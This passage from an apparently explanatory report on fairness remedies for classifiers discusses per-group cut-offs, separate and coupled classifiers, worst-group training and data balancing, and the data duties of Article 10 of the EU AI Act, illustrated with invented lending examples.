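|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The small sample had 1,000 records, including about 11 frauds and 43 older people. A search over more than a thousand settings will find some that look perfect on so few people. The paper calls the deterioration acceptable, but these ratios are far outside its range of 0.8 to 1.2. On a second data set of vehicle insurance records, the same three classifiers stayed within that range on the larger test.

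The target was also doubtful. In the training data, 3.5% of the older people and 1.0% of the younger ones had committed fraud, so a classifier that made no mistakes would flag older people at about 3.5 times the rate of younger ones.

### A cut-off for each group

A team can keep the trained classifier and give each group its own cut-off. This suits a classifier that ranks people well within each group. It takes almost no work, and a team can reverse it in a day. For the lender with cut-offs of 1.20 for the larger group and 2.10 for the smaller, lowering the smaller group's cut-off to 1.20 would raise that group's true positive rate from 46% to 79% without changing any decisions for the larger group. The smaller group's error rate would rise from 7.0% to 12.4%, because the lender would also approve many more defaulters.

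Each applicant's group must be available when the classifier makes the decision. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) point out in *To Split or Not to Split* that using a sensitive attribute this way can be illegal in hiring, while American credit law allows lenders to consider age under certain conditions. A cut-off chosen using only 80 repayers is also as imprecise as a true positive rate measured on the same 80 people.

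Changing the cut-offs cannot fix a score that ranks one group badly. Suppose 40% of each group repay. Repayers' scores average 2 in the larger group but only 1 in the smaller, defaulters' scores average 0 in both, and the standard deviation is 1 throughout. If the lender sets a separate cut-off for each group so that it approves 75% of repayers in both, the false positive rate is 9% in the larger group and 37% in the smaller.

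Equalized odds would require the false positive rates to match too. A stricter cut-off would lower the smaller group's rate but reject more of its repayers, so the lender has to raise the larger group's rate instead. It could do this by ignoring the score for 43% of the larger group's applicants and approving three quarters of them at random. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 37%. The larger group's error rate would double from 16% to 32%, and decisions for the smaller group would not change. The smaller group needs an input that better predicts its members' repayment.

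### Separate and coupled classifiers

If the groups follow different rules, the obvious remedy is to train a separate classifier for each. For the input Z, this works as well as a joint classifier that lets the effect of Z depend on the group.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues measure the benefit of splitting as the worst-off group's loss under the best single classifier, minus the worst-off group's loss under the best separate ones. With unlimited data the benefit is never negative, since each group could use the single classifier. It is largest when the groups have similar inputs but different rules, as with Z, and small when the rules are similar.

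In the case in between, where the groups have different rules and different inputs, the choice of remedy depends on the type of model. In one of the paper's examples, the groups' inputs barely overlap. Members of the group with lower inputs are positive above their group's average, while members of the group with higher inputs are positive below theirs. Any single cut-off is wrong about at least half of one group. A model that can label a middle range as positive is right about almost everyone, so a more flexible joint model does as well as splitting and doesn't need the group column.

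Splitting can harm a group with few records, because its classifier learns from those records alone. The paper's bound on the benefit has an error term that depends on the number of records in the smallest group and on how complex the model is. For a linear classifier with 20 inputs and 2,000 records in the smaller group, the term is about 1.8, although an error rate can never exceed 1. It would fall below 0.05 only with nearly five million records. The bound shows which factors matter, but a lender has to test splitting directly. The paper's tests on 40 public data sets used at least 8,000 records per group, so they are weak evidence for a group of 2,000.

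A compromise is to train two classifiers and tie them together, as Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proposed. The training minimises

both groups' losses + (λ/2)(‖W₊‖² + ‖W₋‖²) + (γ/2)‖W₊ − W₋‖²

where W₊ and W₋ are the two lists of weights and λ is the usual penalty on large weights. The last term penalises differences between the lists. At γ = 0 the classifiers are separate, and at a very large γ they share their weights and differ only in their thresholds. In between, the smaller group borrows from the larger group's records and keeps some freedom to differ. The researchers choose γ by testing values on held-out data.

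They compared this with reweighting in the teacher-mixture model. They varied how much positive records and records from group + counted, and calculated how far each resulting classifier was from meeting each of six fairness criteria. Different criteria came closest to being met at different weights, so a team would have to choose among the criteria. Several were nearly met together only when positives counted a ninth as much as negatives, and at that weight accuracy dropped sharply in both groups. Such a classifier probably predicts "negative" for nearly everyone, so it treats the groups alike but is of little use.

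Coupled classifiers came closest to meeting each of the six criteria at about the same value of γ. That value also gave the smallest gap in accuracy without reducing accuracy for the larger group. The classifiers met the criteria only approximately, so this result is consistent with the proofs that the criteria conflict.

The comparison gives coupling some advantage because the artificial data contain two groups with one linear rule each, which two coupled linear classifiers can represent exactly. A first test on the CelebA portraits gave similar results, but Sarao Mannelli and colleagues warn that more complex correlations in real data may hinder the method. Coupling is worth trying when there is evidence that the groups follow different rules but too few records to train a separate classifier for each. If the best γ is very large, the groups probably don't need different weights.

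### Balancing groups and worst-group training

For networks that rely on a spurious feature, the usual remedies define a group as a combination of label and feature, such as land birds over water. Worst-group training minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, a 2026 paper, notes that this is equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss over all possible mixtures of the groups. The method needs group labels only during training.

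The most common version, Group DRO, works as follows, according to *AIA²* (2026):

1. For each small batch of records, compute the average loss of each group.
2. Raise the weight of the groups with higher losses, by an amount that grows exponentially with the loss. With equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60.
3. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeat.

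Another method, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, gives more weight to the records that model got wrong, and trains again. It needs no group labels for the training records, but it does need a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. Mislabeled records are also likely to be among the first model's mistakes, so the method should work better when the labels are accurate.

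*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which simple balancing, by resampling or reweighting, did about as well as more elaborate methods on common benchmarks. But when a network has more adjustable parameters than training records, discarding majority records can lower the minority's error, while giving the minority more weight does not. This is probably because such a network can fit every training record almost perfectly, so the extra weight multiplies a loss that is already close to zero.

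*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also compared balancing by discarding, repeating or weighting records, using the bird photographs and the CelebA portraits. Average accuracy was high and nearly identical for all of these methods, but the worst group's accuracy varied greatly, so average accuracy is almost no help in choosing between them.

Discarding records is a serious loss when the data set is small. If the lender cut each of the four combinations of group and label to 200 records, it would keep only 800 of its 10,000. Full balance may not be necessary, since *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) finds that a range of unbalanced mixtures can work as well for the worst-performing group. In one of its examples, combining a chosen mixture with Group DRO improved the results further. The method has to estimate how easily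 the model can separate the groups, and according to the paper this estimate can be inaccurate when the data are noisy or training is unstable.

Worst-group training fails when the worst group's error is irreducible. If the lowest achievable error is 10% for the larger group and 14% for the smaller one, then once the smaller group reaches 14%, the objective has the same value whether the larger group's error is 10% or 14%. The larger group's error can therefore be four points higher than necessary, with no benefit to the smaller group. For the input Z, worst-group training gives both groups 50% accuracy, the same as equal weights.

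### Telling an improvement from a loss for one group

Several remedies in this report would narrow or close a gap. The table shows how some of them affect each group's error.

| Remedy (invented examples) | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 more records from the smaller group | 13.4% → 13.4% | 20.7% → 17.4% |
| Discarding 7,200 records from the larger group | 13.4% → 20.7% | 20.7% → 20.7% |
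| Deciding some of the larger group's cases by lot | 16% → 32% | 32% → 32% |
| Equal group weights with input Z | 10% → 50% | 90% → 50% |
| Separate classifiers with input Z | 10% → 10% | 90% → 10% |

Discarding records and deciding cases by lot both close a gap in error rates, but neither makes the classifier more accurate for either group. These methods can be defensible when the groups compete for a fixed number of places, because a wrong approval in one group then takes a place from someone in the other. Otherwise, it is hard to see who benefits.

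A team should compare each group's errors before and after the remedy on the same test records. Only the records whose decisions changed affect this comparison. Suppose a remedy changes 30 decisions in the smaller group, correcting 18 and making 12 wrong. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time if the remedy made no difference.

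### What to document

Whoever reviews the classifier later will need to know why the team chose its remedy. The record should include:

- the count of each combination of group and label, where the records came from, and who assigned the labels and how;
- the evidence for each cause, including the causes that the team ruled out;
- every remedy the team tried, with its settings, such as the weights, the cut-offs or γ;
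- each group's error rates before and after, with intervals, on records that played no part in choosing the remedy;
- the gap that remains, and the reason for accepting it.

The Data Bias Profile of Ceccon and colleagues can go into the same record, as long as nobody treats it as proof of label bias.

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the invented lender's does, but not those that detect financial fraud. Under the 2024 text, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends to use the system, and reflect the setting where it will operate.

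The provider must also keep track of where the data came from and how it labelled and cleaned them, and state what it assumes the data measure. It must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. Article 10 does not specify which tests to run or how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and Ceccon and colleagues criticise such rules as vague.

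Checking for a gap requires knowing each person's group, but European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Article 10 allows a provider to process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Among other conditions, synthetic or anonymous data must be insufficient, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the Act's current consolidated text for the dates that apply. Under the 2024 text, the duties apply to a system already in use before they begin only if its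 design later changes significantly.
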